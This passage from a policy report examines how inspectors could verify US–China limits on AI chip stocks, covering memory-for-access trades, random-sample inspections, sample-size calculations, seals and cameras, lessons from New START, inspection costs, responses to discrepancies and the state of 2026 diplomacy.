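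In trade talks in 2025, Chinese officials asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM. Patel and colleagues point out that they did not ask for more access to TSMC or lithography tools. The United States could offer to license HBM for packaging plants that admit inspectors. Each 910C needs eight stacks of the stockpiled type, so inspectors could compare each delivery with the number of finished chips and rejects. In exchange, China could also open SMIC's and CXMT's plants to inspectors, who could then account for chips that don't use the imported memory.

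The exchange might greatly increase China's chip production. SemiAnalysis estimated that with enough HBM, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. That is nearly 4 million H100e, many times the 264,000 that might go undetected with a 30 per cent uncertainty. The exchange makes sense for the United States only if the agreement also caps China's total stock or limits the amount of memory.

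The other possibility is to sell China finished chips. Nvidia can record the serial number of each chip it exports, so its records would give inspectors a reliable starting point. But McGuire calculates that buying 3 million H200s in one year would give China more computing power than its own industry could produce in any year until at least 2028. China may also not want the chips. Rhodium Group describes Beijing as trying to do without American chips so that its own industry will grow.

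American policy has recently moved towards tighter controls. The November rule on remote access also restricted Chinese designers' use of foreign chip factories, according to Rhodium Group. Supporters of strict controls argue that the United States can risk slowing its own AI development only if China slows down too. A verified limit could slow both countries without the controls, but its supporters would first have to show that inspectors could count Huawei's output. China would be reluctant to let inspectors try while the United States might use the results to tighten the controls.

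The two governments could reduce this risk by exchanging small concessions. The United States might license enough memory for 50,000 chips in return for access to one packaging plant, and license more after inspectors had matched the memory with the chips. China could close the plant again if new sanctions followed, but the United States couldn't take back the chips, so the first deliveries would have to be small enough that losing track of them would not matter much. Fifty thousand 910Cs equal about 38,000 H100e, already slightly more than a state would need to complete 10²⁷ FLOP in a year.

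## Counting chips on site by random sampling

Factory, customs and recycling records show how many chips a state should have. To find out how many it actually has, inspectors must visit its data centres and warehouses. They can't examine every chip in a stock of several million, but if a large share of the listed chips is missing, even a small random sample from the list will almost certainly include a missing chip.

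### An inspection from the list to the rack

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 declared H100s. Before the inspectors arrive, the operator stops moving chips in or out and freezes its list of serial numbers and rack positions, so that it can't remove a missing chip from the list after the inspectors ask to see that chip. If the state has already committed to the list cryptographically, the inspectors can confirm that nobody has changed it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes similar visits to enforce US export controls, and would also have the operator send a rack map, shipping records, and the names and credentials of the staff who will escort the inspectors.

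The inspectors then draw serial numbers at random. The host may suspect them of steering the draw towards a secret project, so each side could write down a number in private, and an agreed program could use the two numbers to select the chips. The operator should have only a few hours to give access to the selected chips, because with more time it could fetch them from somewhere else.

At the rack, inspectors must confirm that the machine contains the listed chip and that nobody has altered it. Labels are weak evidence because they can be faked. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that three men linked to the server maker Supermicro conspired to smuggle servers to China and replaced them with dummies carrying manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore recommends testing that the equipment works. Inspectors can also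 verify a chip's identity using a secret key stored inside it, which is a slower but stronger check.

In that check, the inspector sends the chip a new random number and the chip signs it with its key. A dishonest operator could keep the real chip elsewhere and have the machine in the rack forward the number to it over the network, then relay the signed answer. Inspectors should therefore disconnect the server from the network first, which interrupts its work. They can't easily read the marks on the chip instead, because a heat sink or cooling plate covers it.

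Some owners may not want foreign inspectors on site. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) suggests that they could remove the storage drives from a selected server and send the server to a neutral inspection site. In the export-control proposal's version, the owner has 24 to 48 hours to ship a chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate, a deadline meant to show that the chip hasn't left the country. The deadline is less useful for checking a state's own stock, because a chip from a secret site an hour's drive away would also arrive on time.

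### Missing, unlisted and altered chips

Baker describes three types of inspection, each for a different kind of cheating. In a *diversion detection* inspection, inspectors choose serial numbers from the list and ask to see those chips. In an *undeclared item* inspection, they count the chips in the server rooms and check that selected ones are on the list. In a *tampering detection* inspection, they test whether selected chips still have the features that the agreement requires.

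By picking chips from a site's list and asking to see them, inspectors can discover that a site listing 100,000 chips holds only 95,000. If the site holds 105,000, every chip they ask for will be there, and they can detect the extra 5,000 only by picking chips from the racks and checking whether they are listed. An operator might mix the extra chips in with the declared ones, keep them in a room marked as offices or build a secret room for them. It might also wheel them out of one room while the inspectors are in another. Baker proposes that inspectors compare the building with its floor plans, place cameras in areas that supposedly contain no chips, and search anything that leaves a room they haven't yet inspected. Satellites, or cameras and microphones inside the building, might reveal the construction of a secret room.

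Tampering matters less under a simple stock limit, since an altered chip still counts as a chip. But inspectors who rely on a chip's secret key need to know that nobody has extracted it. Shavit notes that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's security features, but that most such attacks cause visible damage. Inspectors could look for this damage on some of the chips already selected for a presence check.

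### How many chips to check

Suppose a site lists N chips, of which d are missing, and inspectors check n of them. Each missing chip has a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping the sample, so the chance that all d escape is about (1 − n/N)ᵈ. If the inspectors are willing to accept a chance b of missing them all, the number of checks they need is

n ≈ N × (1 − b^(1/d))

The next table applies the formula to a list of 100,000 chips, with b set at 5 per cent.

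| Chips missing | Share of the list | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5% | 60 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 300 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 2,950 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 25,900 |
| 1 | 0.001% | 95,000 |

The sample size needed depends mainly on the share of chips missing. If 5 per cent are missing, each draw has a 95 per cent chance of picking a chip that is present, and the chance that 60 draws in a row all do so is 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5 per cent. This holds whether the list has 10,000 entries or 10 million.

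For a treaty, however, the number of missing chips matters, and the same number is a smaller share of a larger stock. The following table shows how many checks give a 90 per cent chance of detecting missing chips in a stock of 5 million H100s. In each row, the number missing is enough to reach the training limit in a year.

| Training limit | Chips missing | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 32,000 | 360 |
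| 10²⁶ FLOP | 3,200 | 3,600 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 320 | 36,000 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 32 | 347,000 |

For the highest limit, the work is trivial. For the lowest, inspectors would have to check one chip in every fourteen.

In a mixed stock, inspectors should sample fast chips more often than slow ones. A state that wanted to hide 3,200 H100-equivalents could remove 1,280 GB300s instead of 3,200 H100s. If every chip had the same chance of selection, inspectors would need about two and a half times as many checks to detect the missing GB300s as to detect the missing H100s.

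### What a clean sample leaves open

If inspectors check 60 of the 100,000 chips and find all 60, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5,000 are missing from the site. But 4,900 could still be gone, enough to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about eight months. If one of the 60 is missing, the best estimate is that about 1,700 are missing from the whole site, but the true number could plausibly be from 40 to 8,900. The inspectors would need a larger sample to judge how serious the gap was.

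Honest owners will also have some chips out of place. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* cites a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. At that rate, if a site with 100,000 chips had a list three months out of date, inspectors looking for 100 missing chips would also face about 110 innocent errors. The operator should therefore update the list just before freezing it and keep the replaced chips for inspectors to see.

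A sample drawn from a list cannot include chips that their owner left off it. Inspectors can search racks for unlisted chips, but only in the buildings they enter. To find unlisted chips elsewhere, they need supply records, intelligence or a challenge inspection.

Finding a chip in its rack also doesn't show what it has been used for. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists data-centre inspections among ten ways to verify an agreement, but says inspectors would probably need chips that log their own activity to detect forbidden training. Shavit proposes such a log, in which each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was training. Inspectors would read the log when they examined the chip, so the same visit could test both presence and use. However, many chips already sold lack the necessary security features.

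### Seals, cameras and simultaneous visits

The simplest way for a state to pass an inspection is to return the missing chips beforehand. Five thousand H100s fill 625 servers, so a day's notice might be too short to move and reinstall them, but two weeks would be plenty. A state could also lend chips from one site to another. Inspectors could identify borrowed chips by their ID numbers if the chips had secure identities, but not all do. Inspectors can prevent lending by visiting neighbouring sites on the same day.

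Seals and cameras help keep a count valid after the inspectors leave. Inspectors can seal a container of stored chips, or a rack that the agreement requires to be switched off, and on the next visit check the seal instead of the contents. One intact seal on a 72-chip rack saves 72 checks. Seals are less practical on running racks, because technicians have to open them for repairs. If technicians replaced 0.45 per cent of chips a year, they would break the seals on more than a quarter of 72-chip racks each year, and repairs to other parts would break more.

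Scher and Thiergart would put cameras inside the data centre, pointed at the chips, and have both sides monitor the points where equipment enters and leaves. Data centres usually have fences and cameras already, but Scher and Thiergart expect inspectors to prefer installing their own. An operator might try to replace the video with a fake, which AI has made easier. To counter this, the export-control proposal suggests cameras that prove their identity cryptographically and are placed within view of one another. It also suggests borrowing a system from nuclear monitoring that combines cameras with laser scanners to form an invisible boundary around stored items, so that a forger would have to deceive both kinds of sensor at once.

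Remote location checks, which time a chip's replies to servers in known places, could help inspectors decide where to go. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 500 kilometres. The export-control proposal estimates the cost at under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that these checks would scale better than physical inspections but would still need inspections to follow up leads. The checks can't distinguish a declared data centre from a secret one in the next town, and they get no answer from chips that are switched off or disconnected. They would therefore be better at showing that chips haven't gone abroad than at confirming that they're at the right address.

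### What New START inspectors counted

The United States and Russia sampled each other's nuclear forces under New START, which took effect in 2011. Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Ten were at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, but inspectors never counted them all. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* explains that the host gave inspectors a list of the warheads on each missile at the base. The inspectors then chose one missile at random and checked how many warheads it carried. A state that had put extra warheads on some missiles could not know which missile the inspectors would choose.

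This was a tiny statistical sample. If one missile in twenty had carried extra warheads, ten random checks a year would have had a 40 per cent chance of finding one in the first year, and would have taken about six years to reach a 95 per cent chance. But the two sides had other evidence. They exchanged 1,800 notifications in the first year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New START*, and could watch each other's missile bases by satellite. Russia also had only 35 sites to inspect, by the count of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, so 18 visits could cover a large share of them.

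The same quota would be much weaker for chips. Suppose a state keeps 5 million H100s at 100 sites of equal size and secretly removes 10,000. If it takes 100 from each site, inspectors who make 18 visits and check 64 chips each time have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one chip missing. If it takes all 10,000 from one site, inspectors who visit that site will almost certainly notice, but they have only an 18 per cent chance of visiting it that year. Checking more chips on each visit would not raise that 18 per cent chance. A state would therefore do best to take all the chips from one site, and inspectors would need power readings or cameras at the exits to learn which site had changed. Requiring the state to keep its chips at fewer, larger sites would also help.

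New START's inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed. The United States tried to restart them in 2022, but Russia refused, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Russia suspended its participation the next year but promised to keep to the treaty's limits. The Congressional Research Service's *Extension of New START Central Limits* notes that the United States then had to check Russia's compliance with satellites and other national technical means. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 and that the United States had not replied to Russia's offer to keep observing the limits. In late September, the Kremlin said that talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" (*Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

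Losing access to sites would damage a chip agreement more than it would a missile agreement, because satellites can see missile silos but can't count the chips in a rack. Inspection results would also go out of date faster. If the computing power of a stock has grown 2.5-fold in a year, 60 per cent of it was added after last year's count.

### What inspection would cost

Baker estimated that inspectors would need 58,000 to 580,000 checks a year for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a serious violation among 2.5 billion chips. The estimate is a range because Baker assumed a serious violation would take between 10,000 and 100,000 chips. Baker also roughly estimated that the IAEA checks 25,000 seals and 140,000 other items a year, so even the higher figure is only about three and a half times the IAEA's total.

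The assumed stock is cautious, at more than a hundred times the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025. For a stock of 20.2 million, the same formula gives about 460 to 4,700 checks a year. If the stock has since reached 50 million, the range is 1,200 to 11,500.

Baker's assumptions about the violation are less cautious. Under a training limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, inspectors would have to detect 320 missing chips instead of 10,000. Among 50 million chips, that takes about 360,000 checks, or 1.4 million a year if they repeat the sample every quarter. Shavit calculated that catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its completion would take 232,000 checks a year if there were 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. At 1,000 checks a year per inspector, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. But nobody has tested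 how many chips an inspector can check in a year, and the number will be lower if inspectors have to travel between many small sites.

Travel could cost more than the checks themselves. Visiting each of the estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts once a year would require roughly three to ten times as many inspections as the IAEA carries out. Many of these data centres contain no AI chips, but inspectors might have to visit some of them to confirm this.

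Baker estimated the cost of downtime by assuming that each check would put 100 chips out of use for a day. Finding 10,000 missing chips requires checking about 0.023 per cent of the stock, so inspections would take about 0.006 per cent of the world's computing capacity. Even if AI chips produced all of the world's economic output, the share lost would be only about three times what Baker thinks nuclear inspections cost as a share of world output.

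The figure of 100 chips is reasonable for current equipment. Pulling out an H100 server idles eight chips. In Nvidia's newer racks, removing one liquid-cooled tray could interrupt all 72 chips, because they work as a unit. A large training run could lose more computing time, because thousands of chips work in step and may all have to stop when one server is disconnected. If Meta's cluster of 16,384 H100s took ten minutes to restart, each interruption would waste about 114 chip-days. But faulty GPUs interrupted that cluster's training nearly three times a day, so operators already have to deal with such interruptions.

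Inspectors can limit the disruption by checking all the selected chips in a rack on the same day. An annual sample would then take no rack out of use for more than one day a year, or 0.27 per cent of its time, even under the strictest training limit. Inspectors could also confirm most identities electronically and take only a few dozen servers apart to look for tampering. Operators could keep spare servers ready, and the export-control proposal suggests a shared reserve of chips to replace any that inspectors take away. The reserve could be small, because in a stock of 20.2 million chips, 4,700 checks a year would affect about a twentieth as many chips as operators would replace anyway at a rate of 0.45 per cent.

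### Who would do the inspecting

Washington and Moscow used their own inspectors, and under START I each side could have up to 400 people on its list. A rival's inspectors have a strong incentive to search thoroughly, but also to look at things outside the scope of the inspection. An international body would be less threatening, though it would have to recruit people who could tell a working chip from a good replica.

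The export-control proposal favours accredited private auditors because the Bureau of Industry and Security has too few staff to inspect every site. Under a treaty, an auditor paid by the operator would have little incentive to find anything wrong, and the host government could pressure it. Private auditors could still do the routine work if inspectors from a rival country repeated part of it. If the auditors had falsified 5 per cent of 3,600 reported checks, inspectors who repeated 60 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of exposing the fraud.

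Both sides would also have to trust the device that reads the chips' identities. The operator may fear that a foreign device will infect its servers, while the inspectors may fear that a local one will give false readings. The host could supply several identical devices, and the inspectors could choose one to use and another to take home and dismantle. The operator's technicians could handle the servers while the inspectors watched.

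The largest sites might justify resident inspectors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes stationing inspectors at data centres to monitor how chips are used, and compares this to American meat plants, which can't slaughter animals unless a government inspector is present. These inspectors could also count chips. They could draw their sample in secret, then wait for a fault to stop the training run before asking to see the selected chips.

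## Acting on a discrepancy, and how much trust the scheme needs

Suppose inspectors count 25,000 fewer H100-equivalents (H100e) than the records imply. Those chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 46 days, or one of 10²⁷ in about 15 months. The inspectorate doesn't yet know whether anyone has taken them, and other states may have to act before it finds out. Published designs offer little guidance. Koopmanschap and Barten cover detection but leave open what should trigger a response and who should settle disputes. The parties would have to borrow most of the procedure from nuclear and chemical treaties.

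### From a gap to a finding

The next table gives one possible sequence, with illustrative time limits.

| Step | What happens | What it could reveal | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recount | Inspectors check the arithmetic and recount the sites that changed most | Clerical errors and chips in transit | 5 |
| Explanation | The state accounts for the gap in writing | Breakages, resales and late paperwork | 7 |
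| Extra records | Memory makers, importing countries and repair firms supply their own figures | False production, export or scrapping reports | 14 |
| Challenge inspection | Inspectors visit a place that they or another party suspects | Chips at an undeclared site | 5 |
| Finding | The parties decide whether the answers satisfy them | Whether consequences should follow | 7 |

The steps take 38 days. If the chips disappeared on the day of the count, other states would have eight days left to stop a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If the chips disappeared just after the previous quarterly count, that run would already be over, but a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would still need about 11 more months.

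A recount alone will rarely resolve a discrepancy. In the earlier material balance example, a perfect recount would reduce the standard error only from 21,300 to about 20,100, because most of the uncertainty comes from the production figures and the opening stock. Inspectors therefore need records from outside the state.

Inspectors should still ask for an explanation of a discrepancy, because even a false one gives them something to test. Baker writes that Syria told the IAEA some suspicious material was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. Iran denied any activity at one site during a certain period, but commercial satellite images contradicted the denial. If a state claimed that a fire had destroyed 10,000 chips, inspectors could ask for the wreckage, the insurance claim and the orders for replacements.

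During the investigation, the state could switch off 25,000 H100e at a monitored site. Even if the missing chips were running somewhere, the state's total working capacity would then not exceed what it had declared. An honest state would lose some computing time until it explained the gap.

### Challenge inspections

If the records don't explain the gap, inspectors may need to enter a place the state never declared. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed include challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. The value of these inspections depends heavily on who can block them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request an inspection, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, an inspection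 would need votes in favour from 30 of the 51 council members.

The IAEA can request special inspections under its comprehensive agreements, but Baker finds that in practice it needs credible evidence of a violation first, so it rarely requests them. It didn't conduct one in Syria even after Israel bombed a building that news outlets suspected of housing a reactor. Visits under the Additional Protocol are easier to arrange, usually at 24 hours' notice, because they don't imply an accusation. A chip agreement could similarly give each party a yearly quota of visits that need no justification. The quota would also limit how often a rival could use inspections to spy or to disrupt a company's work.

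The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the host up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the suspected site. An operator might be able to empty a small data centre in that time, so chip inspectors would need to watch the exits from the start.

### False alarms and ignored ones

Suppose an agreement has 20 members. In any year, each has a 2 per cent chance of hiding a large number of chips, which the accounts would reveal 95 per cent of the time. Each honest member has a 5 per cent chance of setting off a false alarm. On average, the inspectorate would see about one false alarm a year and one real alarm every two and a half years. Only 28 per cent of alarms would be real, so an inspectorate that accused states after the first alarm would usually be wrong. If a second, independent check had the same error rates, 88 per cent of the cases that failed both checks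 would be real.

The American government cited unexplained gaps in Iraq's weapons accounts as part of its case for invading in 2003. UN inspectors had spent years comparing the chemical and biological weapons Iraq had made with those it had used or destroyed. Iraq had destroyed many of them secretly in 1991 and kept poor records, so the figures never balanced. About 550 shells filled with mustard gas, for example, were unaccounted for. After the invasion, American search teams found no stockpiles. A state that scraps chips without witnesses could find it just as hard to prove that it no longer has them.

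Ignoring alarms is dangerous too. If inspectors attribute a gap of 25,000 H100e to measurement error every year, a government learns roughly how many chips it can take. Other members may also conclude that the limits no longer bind anyone.

### Who would decide, and what would follow

In a two-party agreement, each government judges the other's compliance. New START had a joint commission where American and Russian officials could raise questions, but it couldn't rule against either side. Under the earlier treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States accused Russia of a violation about five years after Russia began developing a banned missile, according to Baker. Russia denied the charge, nobody had the authority to settle the dispute, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Baker thinks the United States probably discovered the missile before it gave Russia a substantial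 advantage. Five years after the accusation, Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles.

An agreement with many members could have a governing body that votes, like the IAEA's 35-member board. Under the agency's model text, the board can report a state to the UN Security Council if the agency is "not able to verify" that no nuclear material has been diverted, even without proof of diversion. A chip agreement would need a similar rule, because inspectors may never find the missing chips.

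However, a vote can take years. Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz became public in August 2002, but the board did not find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005, and the Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006. In that time, a state with 32,000 hidden H100e could complete four runs of 10²⁷ FLOP. The Security Council would also be useless against the United States and China, the two states that matter most, because each can veto its decisions. Requiring both governments to approve each finding would create the same problem.

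Some consequences should therefore be automatic. The agreement could count missing chips towards a state's cap until the state explained them, and members that make chips or memory could suspend deliveries. A suspension would hurt most importers badly but have less effect on a state with its own chip industry. Other members could go further and impose sanctions or stop observing the limits themselves. The MIRI draft also considers disabling the chips of a state that keeps violating the agreement, but doing so by force against a nuclear power could start a war.

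### Finding sites that the accounts leave out

This procedure starts with a gap in the accounts, but chips that a state has hidden since before the baseline leave no gap. The parties therefore need an independent search for undeclared sites. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) similarly says that self-reporting by AI developers does not replace external oversight.

The IAEA's record supports this. Baker counts four states in which the agency investigated sites that proved to be secret nuclear plants: Iran, Iraq, North Korea and Syria. The agency's ordinary procedures did not start any of these investigations. Intelligence agencies were the IAEA's main or only source in Iran, North Korea and Syria, while in Iraq inspectors had exceptional powers from the Security Council after the Gulf War. Almost all of this evidence comes from states without an Additional Protocol in force, so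 it may understate what inspectors can find with better access.

Baker found no known case of a state diverting a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. Iraq and Yugoslavia planned such diversions but never carried them out. Regular inspections probably discouraged cheating at declared sites, although few states tried to build a bomb at all. Baker's conclusion also relies on the published literature, which would not record a diversion that nobody had noticed.

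Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities housing AI chips are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100e, and much harder to detect below that. A site of that size would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but need cooling equipment normally seen on much larger buildings. The 10,000 figure rests on a single open-source analysis that used a computer program to classify buildings in satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Four sites are too few to show exactly where detection fails, and intelligence agencies may do better.

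The figure is also for a site that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out deliberately concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they expect the larger ones to be difficult to hide. A 10,000 H100e site would take just over three years to complete 10²⁷ FLOP.

Challenge inspections can't close this gap by themselves. If 400 buildings in a country could contain a hidden cluster and inspectors may visit 20 a year, random visits have a 5 per cent annual chance of reaching the right one. Inspectors need tips from spies, intercepted messages or employees to narrow the list. But in an agreement between the United States and China, most tips about one country would come from the other, and the accused state could dismiss them as disinformation. Inspectors would have to check a tip against their own evidence before acting, and the agency that supplied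 it might refuse to reveal how it got the information.

### What the parties would still have to trust

Inspections can reduce how much each side takes on faith, but each would still have to trust the other a good deal. Supporters nonetheless often present verification as a substitute for trust. Amodo, a hardware company that builds verification equipment and so has an interest in the claim, argues in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that verification could let both countries pace AI development "without having to naively trust one another". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also makes verification central because the parties lack trust.

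Each party would still have to believe that the other's baseline left out no large stock. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival has a hidden site, and expects a year of searching to find such a site half the time. If the search finds nothing, the government should lower its estimate to 11 per cent. A government that began at 60 per cent would still be at 43 per cent. Another year of the same search would reassure them less, because methods that missed a site once are likely to miss it again.

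The parties also have to trust the inspectors, who could be incompetent, take bribes or spy for their own governments. Independent testing can show that a verification device works, but not that the person using it is honest. According to Amodo, the start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification devices on racks of H100 servers and publishes the results, including failures.

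Finally, each side has to expect that access will continue. Baker notes that states abandoned all three major agreements meant to stop North Korea and Iran from developing nuclear weapons, although they complied with two of them for years. The United States left the Iran deal in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within the deal's main limits. In 2022 Iran removed 27 of the IAEA's cameras, and the agency lost track of how many centrifuges the country was making. Chip inspectors who lost access for a year would have a similar gap in their records, which they might never be able to fill.

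### Leaving the agreement

A state with a large declared stock may gain more by leaving the agreement than by cheating. Suppose it has declared 5 million H100e and can use a tenth of them efficiently in one training run. After leaving, it could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 23 days, whereas 32,000 hidden H100e would take a year. Other states would know from accurate accounts how much computing power it had, but the accounts wouldn't slow its training.

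The nuclear non-proliferation treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect, and announced in January 2003 that it would leave the next day. A government that had decided to break out might similarly disregard the MIRI draft's one-year notice period.

Physical limits would be more dependable than a notice period. If the state had only 500,000 H100e and could again use a tenth of them, the same run would take nearly eight months. Keeping chips switched off in monitored storage, or removing the fast links between them, would also give other states time to respond. But these measures would let the chips do less useful work, and a state might reasonably refuse them unless its rival accepted them too.

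### Whether imperfect detection is enough

Sceptics can argue that a state would accept considerable risk for a decisive lead in AI, that a small hidden site may escape detection, and that nobody could punish the United States or China severely enough to deter them. The usual reply is that inspectors don't have to catch every violation, only enough to make cheating not worth the risk.

Suppose a state would gain G from a successful violation and lose L if others caught it in time to deny it that gain. Cheating is a bad bet if the chance of detection is greater than G / (G + L). If others detect the violation only after the training run is finished, the state keeps the gain but still suffers the loss, so the chance has to be greater than G / L.

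| Loss if caught | Chance needed if detection comes in time | Chance needed if it comes too late |
|---|---|---|
| Four times the gain | 20% | 25% |
| Equal to the gain | 50% | 100% |
| Half the gain | 67% | No chance is high enough |

The reply is therefore sound when penalties are heavy or violations take a long time. A state that must run a secret site for three years, with a 20 per cent chance of exposure each year, has a 49 per cent chance of being caught. It also can't be sure what its rival's intelligence agencies can see. The reply is weak when a short training run would give a state a decisive advantage. Even then, leaders who feared losing control of the resulting system would expect a smaller gain from cheating.

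Deterring a cheater is also easier than reassuring an honest state. A 20 per cent chance of detection might stop a cautious government from cheating, but its rival would still expect inspectors to miss four violations out of five. Baker points out that weak verification can tempt a state to break an agreement first, for fear that the other side will. Both sides therefore need a much higher chance of detection than deterrence alone would require.

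### Where the diplomacy stands

Outside government, interest in verification grew during 2026. On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures. Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter asks governments to prepare such tools and does not call for a slowdown now. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts favour a deal like nuclear arms control agreements.

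Shih and colleagues' joint study, published through the Safe AI Forum in November, shows that American and Chinese researchers can work together on verification. It discusses three approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, but as a research paper it commits neither government to anything.

Official talks have been much more modest. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* listed an AI dialogue among the main results of the May 2026 summit in Beijing, but expected concerns about access and verification to make the talks fragile. After another summit in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. It was unclear which incidents would qualify (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). By mid-November,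 the two governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). A similar channel could carry the first questions about missing chips, but only if the two governments agreed to discuss chips.

At their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks and said that AI must remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according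 to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how that would work.

Neither the official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Berkowitz's list of the September outcomes mentions counting chips. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were excluded from the September talks. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect new American chip restrictions to strain relations further. To negotiate chip accounting, Washington would have to discuss the hardware it has so far kept out of the talks.
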